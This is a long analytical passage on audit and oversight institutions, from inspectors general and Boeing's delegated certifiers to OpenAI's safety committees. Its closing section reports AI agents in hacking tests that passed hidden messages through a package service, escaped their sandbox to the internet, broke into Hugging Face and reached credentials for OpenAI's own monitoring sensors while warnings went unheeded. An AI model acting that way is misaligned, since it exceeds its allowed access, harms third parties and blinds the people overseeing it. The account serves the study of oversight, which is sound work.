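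Congress tightened the rule again in 2022. The president must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2022 law also limits the use of leave during the notice period and restricts who may fill the post temporarily, so that a president can't easily replace an inspector general with a loyal outsider. Joe Biden followed the new procedure in 2024 when he removed the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board.

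### Two reporting lines instead of one

The corporate audit unit that Schuett recommends for AI developers reports to the board, whose members may share the chief executive's wish to go ahead. An inspector general also reports outside the agency, to Congress, which can hold hearings and cut the agency's budget. Some members of Congress will usually belong to a party that gains from exposing the agency's mistakes.

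Reporting to both Congress and the agency head also has drawbacks. Agency staff may tell an auditor less if they expect Congress to publicize it, whereas a company's auditor can promise more discretion. An inspector general also needs a working relationship with the agency head, who decides whether to carry out most of the inspector general's recommendations.

The president can fire the inspectors general of the main departments. In smaller agencies, the head or governing board usually appoints and removes the inspector general, though a board needs a two-thirds majority to remove one. A company can instead protect both its auditor and its safety chief by leaving decisions about their dismissal to a board committee.

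| Question | Corporate internal auditor | Inspector general of a large department | CIA inspector general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints and removes? | Usually the board's audit committee | The president, with Senate consent to the appointment | The same |
| Who pays? | The company, under a budget the board approves | Congress, through a separate account | The same |
| What may they see? | What the board authorizes | The agency's records, with few exceptions | The agency's records |
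| What may they decide? | What to examine and recommend | The same | The same, unless the director blocks the inquiry |
| Whom do they report to? | The board | The agency's head, Congress and the public | The director and the intelligence committees |
| What if leaders reject the advice? | The board can step in | Congress can step in | The committees can step in, mostly in secret |

### Inspectors general in secret agencies

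The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is probably the closest match to a classified AGI project. Congress gave it a statutory inspector general in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. The agency's previous inspector, who worked for the director, had failed to uncover important facts about the affair.

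A separate statute governs the CIA's inspector general and doesn't require the inspector general to publish audits. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute requires experience in foreign intelligence, which largely limits the candidates to people from the agencies under review. An AGI project would have the same difficulty finding an auditor who understood the work but had no ties to the people doing it.

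The CIA director may block an inquiry by the agency's inspector general if the director decides that this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days, and the inspector general may add comments. The heads of the Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments have similar powers over inquiries into certain sensitive matters, such as intelligence operations. Congress must receive notice when they use these powers.

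Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid, since an audit can expose an undercover source. But in an AGI project, nearly everything worth auditing could count as a national security matter. The duty to notify Congress keeps the exception from undoing the rule. A leader trying to avoid that notice might find it easier to let the audit begin and then withhold the documents.

### The CIA's detention program

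In January 2003, the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, began a review of the agency's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after the head of the clandestine service told him of a prisoner's death and of interrogators who used unauthorized methods. His report of May 2004 was severe, despite the risk that a career CIA officer like him would protect the agency. It described interrogators who threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. Interrogators had also waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times. Justice Department lawyers had approved waterboarding, but Helgerson found that interrogators used it more often, and with far more water, than the lawyers had been told.

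Helgerson's staff interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 38,000 pages of documents. They also watched the CIA's interrogation videotapes and compared them with the written logs. They found that some tapes were blank and that 21 hours were missing. The CIA destroyed the tapes in 2005, so the staff's work preserved a record of evidence that nobody can now examine directly.

The report had a limited effect on the program. The CIA had already stopped waterboarding in March 2003, more than a year before Helgerson finished. Director George Tenet suspended the harshest techniques in June 2004, but interrogators were using some of them again within weeks. In May 2005, Justice Department lawyers cited Helgerson's findings in new opinions that still approved the techniques, with more medical supervision. Congress was slow to respond, partly because the CIA at first let only the leaders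 of the intelligence committees see the report. Other members did not see it until 2006, and the public did not get a detailed version until 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it.

In 2007, a later director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's office after CIA officers complained that its investigators were slow and unfair. He gave the job to one of his own advisers. Some members of Congress saw the inquiry as an attempt to intimidate the office. In early 2008, Hayden announced that Helgerson had agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his office and an official to check the quality of its work.

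These changes were reasonable in themselves, and an auditor who can ruin careers should be accountable to someone. But Helgerson had criticized the agency's leaders, and now an aide to its director was judging his work. Later in 2008, Congress created a council of inspectors general with an Integrity Committee, which handles allegations against council members and consists mostly of inspectors general from other agencies. If an AGI project has only one auditor, she has no such peers, so complaints about her would have to go to someone outside the project.

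### What the reviews changed

In a 2013 study, Shirin Sinnar, the legal scholar who also studied the Homeland Security civil rights office, examined several reviews by national security inspectors general, including Helgerson's. She found that the best of them exposed secret practices, identified violations that no court had considered and led agencies to change their rules. They did much less for the victims, and senior officials rarely suffered consequences.

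One of the successes she describes involved national security letters, which let the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) demand certain phone and financial records without a judge's approval. Congress told the Justice Department's inspector general to review them, and in 2007 he reported that agents had also sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters". Many of these claimed an emergency that did not exist or promised a subpoena that nobody had requested. The FBI banned exigent letters and set up a compliance office. It gave up little by doing so, since it could still obtain most of the records lawfully.

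The same office's 2003 review of immigrants detained after September 11 was less successful. It covered 762 people and found that the authorities had held many of them for months with little evidence of a link to terrorism. It also described guards in Brooklyn slamming detainees against walls. The Justice Department changed some procedures, but when former detainees sued, the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that they could not seek damages from the senior officials responsible for the detention policy.

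It seems that an inspector general can correct a practice that leaders will give up when embarrassed, but has much less influence over a policy they are determined to keep. In an AGI project, researchers might fix their logging after a critical audit while the chief executive keeps a training schedule that leaves no time to read the logs.

### The fight over FBI records

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors general access to "all" of an agency's records. But from 2010, the FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other laws restricted the disclosure of grand jury testimony, wiretaps and credit reports. The department's leaders usually granted access in the end, but the inspector general had to get permission from the people he was investigating, and the process delayed his reviews.

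In 2014, 47 inspectors general complained to Congress about such restrictions. The following year, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel largely sided with the FBI. It concluded that the Act's general reference to "all" records did not override the specific limits in the other laws, so the inspector general could see the restricted material for many of his reviews but not all.

Congress settled the dispute with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which gives inspectors general access to agency records regardless of other laws, unless a statute expressly limits that access. The second reporting line worked here because the inspectors general took the dispute to Congress, which could change the law. But the process took six years, and AI models are released so quickly that a similar delay would make an AGI project's records useless for any decision about the models they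 described.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service counts 18, while AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, an Associated Press report, puts the number at 17, including those of all but two cabinet agencies. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Trump gave Congress neither 30 days' notice nor case-specific reasons. He told reporters that some people thought some of the inspectors general were unfair or not doing their jobs, and called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do."

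The agencies then cut off the inspectors general from devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued in February. They asked Judge Ana Reyes to return them to their posts until Trump removed them lawfully, and to award them back pay.

On September 24, 2025, Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act (CBS News, *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*), but she refused to reinstate the fired inspectors general. If she did, Trump could notify Congress and remove them again after 30 days. The plaintiffs had to show irreparable harm, and she reasoned that losing those 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She did not decide whether the Constitution allows Congress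 to require the notice, and put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*.

The judge's reasoning is sound for the plaintiffs' own losses, but the notice period mainly protects Congress, which was not a plaintiff. The notice gives members a month to ask why the president wants to remove an inspector general, and gives the inspector general time to finish a report or send a seven-day letter. The top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee had written to Trump asking for his reasons, but he had not replied by the time of the ruling. By then, the Senate had confirmed a replacement at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

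The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* in June 2026, and its effect on inspectors general is unclear. The Act never limited the president's grounds for removing them, so the ruling took no such protection away. However, the government could argue that the notice rule also interferes with the president's power. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the Court's remaining exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". Inspectors general might have trouble qualifying, since they issue subpoenas and some of their investigators make arrests.

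In July, Reyes set a schedule, beginning in August, for both sides to prepare requests for a final judgment. The plaintiffs had won no remedy by then, and back pay was undecided.

The offices' staff may also become easier to fire. In March 2026, the board that hears federal employees' appeals ruled that nobody, including Congress, may restrict the president's power to remove certain officials below the top level. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* reports that a federal appeals court will hear two former immigration judges' challenge in the fall. Their lawyer says the government's argument could let a president fire every civil servant at will.

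Other changes have weakened the offices without amending the Act. The Congressional Research Service reports that vacancies have remained high, partly because nominations have moved slowly, and that some offices have political appointees in management positions. It also cites a Partnership for Public Service analysis that found some offices issued far fewer reports than usual in the first half of fiscal year 2026.

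In September 2025, the White House budget office declined to release money for the inspectors general's council, which shut down for more than a month. The council hosts a shared website for audit reports and some individual offices' sites. While these were offline, the public lost access to many reports and several web pages for reporting fraud. An auditor whose main power is to publish depends on such services, and an AGI project that hosted its auditor's files on its own servers could cut off public access to them just as easily.

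### Who would take Congress's place

Suppose an AGI project's auditor discovers that researchers have let a model change its own training code, although the safety plan forbids it. Under a rule like the seven-day letter, the chief executive would have a week to forward her finding to a designated recipient. For an inspector general's report, that recipient is Congress, which can stop a program by passing a law or withholding money. The auditor herself could report the breach but could not pause the training run.

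In a private project, the independent directors are the obvious recipients of the letter because they can dismiss the chief executive. But they have a duty to a company that may lose billions if the run stops, so I would not rely on them alone. A regulator should receive the letter on the same day. To check the letter and act on it, the regulator would need its own technical staff, clearance to see the evidence, and legal power to suspend the run.

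For a state-run project, Congress could keep its usual role, but too few members might see the auditor's findings, as with the CIA review, or members might agree to withhold them, as with the Atomic Energy Commission's accident study. Members of both parties should receive the auditor's letters at the same time, with help from scientists who don't work for the project. Congress could also make funding for a disputed run stop unless the project's leaders answered the auditor's letter in writing by a fixed date. A president could still fire the auditor, but this would not restart the funding.

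The auditor would also need better protection from dismissal than most inspectors general have. The Postal Service's inspector general serves a seven-year term, and removal requires cause and the written agreement of seven of the nine postal governors and three members of a separate regulatory commission. A private AGI developer could adopt a similar rule in its charter, with the regulator's consent replacing the commission's, if the law gave the regulator that role. The regulator should also control the auditor's access to the building and computer systems, so that the chief executive could not lock her out when he decided to fire her.

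## Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports partly to Congress. US aviation law creates a similarly divided role inside private companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner design, lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of that work. When one of these employees approves a design, she has a legal duty to the FAA, but the manufacturer pays her and decides whether to promote her.

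This arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its conclusions are harsh, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and about two dozen interviews.

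### How the delegation worked

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005, it created the Organization Designation Authorization, which delegates the work to a unit of the company instead. Boeing received its authorization in 2009, according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 reviewers of its own, with little FAA involvement.

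Boeing's ordinary engineers supplied designs and test data, and the reviewers decided whether these met the FAA's rules. The FAA was supposed to check the riskier parts of the reviewers' work before issuing a certificate, and to review novel or safety-critical features itself. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

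The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 employees, only about half of them engineers. The Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA communicated with its specialists through Boeing managers, which spared the specialists many routine inquiries. But after the crashes, the FAA commissioned a review by several aviation authorities, which concluded that this arrangement kept those employees from freely communicating their concerns.

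### What the reviewers knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, the software could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

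Several reviewers knew of parts of the problem, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documents:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four reviewers knew of this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
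- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A reviewer agreed to the plan.
- In 2015, a reviewer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In 2016, a reviewer raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Boeing did not properly address them, and he did not tell the FAA.

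In March 2016, Boeing's program leaders approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, an off-duty pilot on the same aircraft recognized the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. That crew's captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days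 later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Unlike NASA's safety staff before the Challenger launch, Boeing's reviewers took part in the key discussions. Some of them asked the right questions, but their concerns did not reach the FAA. Staying silent did not always break a rule, because the FAA often did not require reviewers to pass on such information.

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the unit about pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 members responded, roughly a third of the unit if it was already at its later size. Of the reviewers who responded, 39 percent said they had experienced "undue pressure", most of them more than once, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures may not represent the whole unit, because people with a grievance may have been either more eager or more afraid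 to respond. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure, but employees who know how to report it may still think it unsafe to do so.

### One reviewer's decision

Suppose a reviewer finds a flaw a month before certification. She can report it to the FAA or accept her manager's assurance that pilots will cope. If she considers only what each choice means for her, she will report it when

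p × q × b > c

Here *p* is the probability that the flaw will cause a crash if nobody fixes it, and *q* is the probability that her report gets it fixed. The term *b* is the value she personally places on preventing the crash, which includes her conscience and her reputation, and *c* is what she loses in pay, promotion and goodwill at work by reporting.

In an example with invented numbers, *p* is 1 percent and *q* is 25 percent. She would give up $2 million to avoid having let a crash happen, and reporting would cost her $50,000. The left side comes to $5,000, a tenth of the cost, so she keeps quiet. Even if she thought a crash was ten times as likely, the two sides would only be equal.

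The public would want her to speak up. If a crash would cost society $10 billion, her report is worth $25 million on average, 500 times what she loses by making it. But she bears that loss herself within months, while other people get nearly all the benefit. The benefit is also invisible unless the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and in 99 cases out of 100 it would not have. Her colleagues may then remember her as the engineer who delayed the program unnecessarily.

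Some reviewers questioned MCAS inside Boeing but did not go to the FAA, perhaps because going to the regulator can damage a career, while asking a question at a meeting carries little risk. When four people know of the same alarming test, each can also assume that somebody else will report it.

A duty to report adds a term to the left side, *k*, the penalty she can expect for staying silent:

p × q × b + k > c

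| Reform | What changes | Left side | Cost to her | Does she report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | $5,000 | $50,000 | No |
| The regulator sets her pay and must approve her dismissal | *c* falls to $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | No |
| She reports directly to a regulator who can withhold approval | *q* rises to 80 percent | $16,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Both of these | *q* rises and *c* falls | $16,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
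| A duty to report, with a one-in-five chance that an audit catches her silence and a $300,000 penalty | *k* rises to $60,000 | $65,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

With these numbers, protecting a reviewer's job doesn't help if nobody acts on her report, and a powerful regulator doesn't help if she is still afraid to call. The duty to report works by itself, because an auditor can find a buried concern in the files even if no aircraft crashes. But a heavy penalty for silence would encourage reviewers to report every trivial doubt, which about 45 officials would have to sort through. The penalty might also deter good engineers from taking the job.

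*c* would be even larger in an AGI project that was the only developer, because a reviewer who left would have to leave the field. Staff who leave an AI company's safety team today can look for similar work at a rival.

### The 2020 law and what followed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document. The Act kept the reviewers as Boeing employees but changed several of their incentives.

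| Question | During the MAX's certification | Under the 2020 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the reviewers? | Boeing, with little FAA involvement | Boeing, but the FAA must approve new ones |
| Who pays them? | Boeing | Boeing |
| What may they see? | Boeing's designs and test data | The same |
| What may they decide? | Whether a design complies, on delegated tasks | The same, but the FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behavior before delegating novel critical features |
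| Whom do they report to? | Boeing's managers, who pass issues to the FAA | Boeing's managers, with direct access to an FAA adviser |
| What if managers overrule them? | The concern can end inside Boeing | They can take it to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work break the law |

Direct access to the FAA raises *q*, and the ban on interference lowers *c*. The Act also puts a duty on the company as well as on the individual reviewer, because manufacturers must disclose any system, such as MCAS, that can move critical flight controls without a pilot's command.

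The Act also ordered an expert panel to examine manufacturers' delegated units and safety culture. In February 2024, the panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and its workers, and that employees who checked the company's aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. The panel acknowledged that Boeing had reorganized the unit to make retaliation harder, but thought retaliation was still possible through salaries and layoff rankings. In the model's terms, *c* had fallen but was still a problem three years after the law passed.

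The FAA was also slow to carry out the Act, which required it to make manufacturers have a formal system for managing safety. It had still not finalized the rule when a senator discussed the panel's findings at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

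### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the plug to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the bolts that held it in place, and the company had no record of the removal.

An FAA inspector, not a Boeing employee, issued the Alaska aircraft's final airworthiness certificate. The FAA had taken back that task for every new 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. The inspector also failed to notice that the bolts were missing, and his independence did not help him find a repair that nobody had written down. The Navy's submarine program treats a missing record as a reason to withhold certification, but that works only if the inspector knows a record should exist.

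In August 2023, the FAA had already tried to let Boeing issue the certificates again, but the door-plug failure halted the plan. According to the aviation blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA made the decision without objective criteria and based its case for the 787 on only three inspections.

The FAA was more careful in its next attempt. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, and from late September Boeing and the FAA issued final certificates for the two models in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) compared eight months of results and said that production quality had been similar whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. On July 20, 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing all of them.

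Alternating weeks were a much better test than three inspections. However, Boeing wanted its authority back and knew the FAA was watching, so its reviewers had a good reason to be strict. Final certificates also depend on whether a finished aircraft matches an approved design, while MCAS was a flaw in the design itself. The July decision did not let Boeing approve its new MAX 7 and MAX 10 designs itself. The FAA still audits production, and *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that Boeing had to complete one such audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 assembly line.

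### The case for keeping reviewers inside the company

The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. View from the Wing puts its certification staff at roughly 400 engineers, compared with at least 40,000 at Boeing. People who have spent years working on a new flight-control system usually understand it best, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. Delegation also lets the FAA's inspectors spend more time on the factory floor, where they are more likely to catch a problem like the missing bolts.

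Supporters can also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than ten million flights a year. This is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence about the 2005 version, because airlines were still flying many aircraft designed under the older system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that the FAA grounded both the 787 and the MAX, which Boeing developed under the newer program.

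Moving every reviewer to the FAA would not remove the pressure either. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 34 percent of respondents said fear of retribution was one reason employees did not report safety issues.

A regulator overseeing a sole AGI developer would depend on the company's staff even more than the FAA does, because nobody outside would have worked on a comparable system. The regulator could keep reviewers inside the developer but pay them from a fee charged to the company, decide their promotions and bar the company from dismissing them without its consent. Reviewers would see the same test results as the researchers and send their findings to the regulator and the company at the same time. This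 would remove most of the financial cost of objecting, though reviewers might still be reluctant to delay the work of people they see every day.

They might also hope to work for the developer one day. Regulators often address this by making officials wait a year or two before joining a company they oversaw. With only one developer, a reviewer who wanted to go back to building models couldn't do so anywhere else during the wait, so the rule could drive away many of the people best able to do the job.

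## OpenAI's safety teams and committees, 2023 to 2026

A Boeing employee who certified aircraft for the FAA could, in principle, take a concern to the regulator. No US agency licenses AI models, so the people who review OpenAI's models for danger answer to the company's leaders and, above them, a board committee. OpenAI has reorganized both levels several times since 2023. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published enough about the break-in to show which warnings its staff saw and how they responded.

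### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could help kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. When a model reaches "High" capability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

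Staff test each model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges how capable the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the full board can reverse it.

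The Safety Advisory Group therefore has no stop authority. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leaders can also decide without consulting the group, which cannot "filibuster". This corresponds to the version of the four-unit AGI project in which the run starts despite the safety reviewers' memo.

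The chief executive's side also controls the rules, since the group can only recommend changes to the framework. Leaders may relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without one, provided they announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and do not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A sole developer could never use this exception, so this is one of the few ways that having no rival would make the rules stricter.

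Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, so a chief executive who overruled the group would have trouble hiding it from them. Employees can also report violations internally, although OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in 2026 may make some hesitate.

### The board and its safety committee

OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded that the dispute was not about safety. The episode still showed that a board's right to fire a chief executive gives it little power if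 the staff can leave with him. Employees of a sole developer would have no rival developer to join, so its board might be in a stronger position.

The new board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* reports that its members also included the chief scientist and the head of security, and that its first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety practices over 90 days. Altman was therefore helping to assess practices he was responsible for, much like the NASA official who held four posts and reviewed his own advice.

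In September 2024, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

The committee gained some protection from outside in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. In September, after several deaths that families linked to ChatGPT, they told the company's lawyers that safety was "a non-negotiable priority", as The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reported. They let the restructuring go ahead in October, on conditions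 that the Delaware attorney general summarized in a public statement:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the company's directors.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
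- The foundation must notify the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are better than a charter that the company can rewrite, because OpenAI made the promises to officials who can take it to court. But the committee's separation from the company is still limited. Delaware required only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to have no seat on the company's board, and gave the foundation a year to comply. The committee also relies heavily on executives for information.

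| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints and removes the members? | The chief executive or his delegate | The foundation's board |
| Who pays? | OpenAI, whose leaders also fund the safety work | The framework gives it no budget of its own |
| What may they see? | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Whatever they require leaders to hand over |
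| What may they decide? | What to recommend | Whether to require safeguards or halt a release |
| Whom do they report to? | The chief executive or his delegate | The foundation's board |
| What if leaders disagree? | Leaders proceed | On paper, executives cannot override a halt |

### Superalignment and the teams that followed

In July 2023, OpenAI founded the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent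 and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power.

Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had much more to do, and OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. But no mechanism enforced the promise of chips for the team, so whoever allocated them could give them to a product instead, as the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor division had diverted money from safety experiments to breeder reactors.

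OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. OpenAI said it fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry.

The third case is disputed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the rules, a Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI was advertising for someone to lead this work in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the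 team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times. Scandinaro moved to research on self-improving AI. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left that month as OpenAI merged safety into its research organization.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. The two sides agree that different people now handle different risks, but dispute whether this still amounts to a team.

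The change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that specialists who work beside the engineers understand the models better, and that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten. But a reviewer inside a research group may find it harder to tell that group to stop. These events show that safety staff had little security in their positions. They don't prove capture, since nobody has shown that a safety reviewer changed a verdict to please a colleague. Madison expected people to defend their offices out of ambition, which is difficult when those offices may be abolished within a year.

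### What internal monitoring missed before the break-in

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack by giving them software to break into. It runs these tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switches off many safeguards to see what the models can do without them. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

About two months earlier, in May, agents in training runs had started leaving notes for one another through a shared service that supplied them with software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report. By May 26, some had used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team saw examples of both behaviors at about that time.

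On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and shut it down. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and let cyber tests resume on July 7.

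By July 8, the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, looking for solutions to their test problems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents getting out, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the 956 stored secrets they could read there included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

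OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although one group of employees had seen the board in May and another had identified it in June. Similarly, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not tell the shuttle program's leaders about the launch constraint before the Challenger accident. In either case, a safety unit with full authority to halt work would have needed to know about the problem before it could use that authority.

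OpenAI also uses software to read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. This monitoring might have caught the agents, but OpenAI had not applied it to every run in which models used tools. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which means the riskiest model had less supervision in the laboratory than those products had.

The formal review process was also poorly suited to this case. The Preparedness Framework mostly applies just before deployments, including some internal ones. It covers models still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest they could pose a severe risk. The board committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but this model was never going to be released.

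OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The public account of those signals comes mainly from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on the company's premises. But Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that OpenAI defined the incident as running from July 7 to July 13. That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the warnings of May and June.

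### The pauses of 2026 and who ordered them

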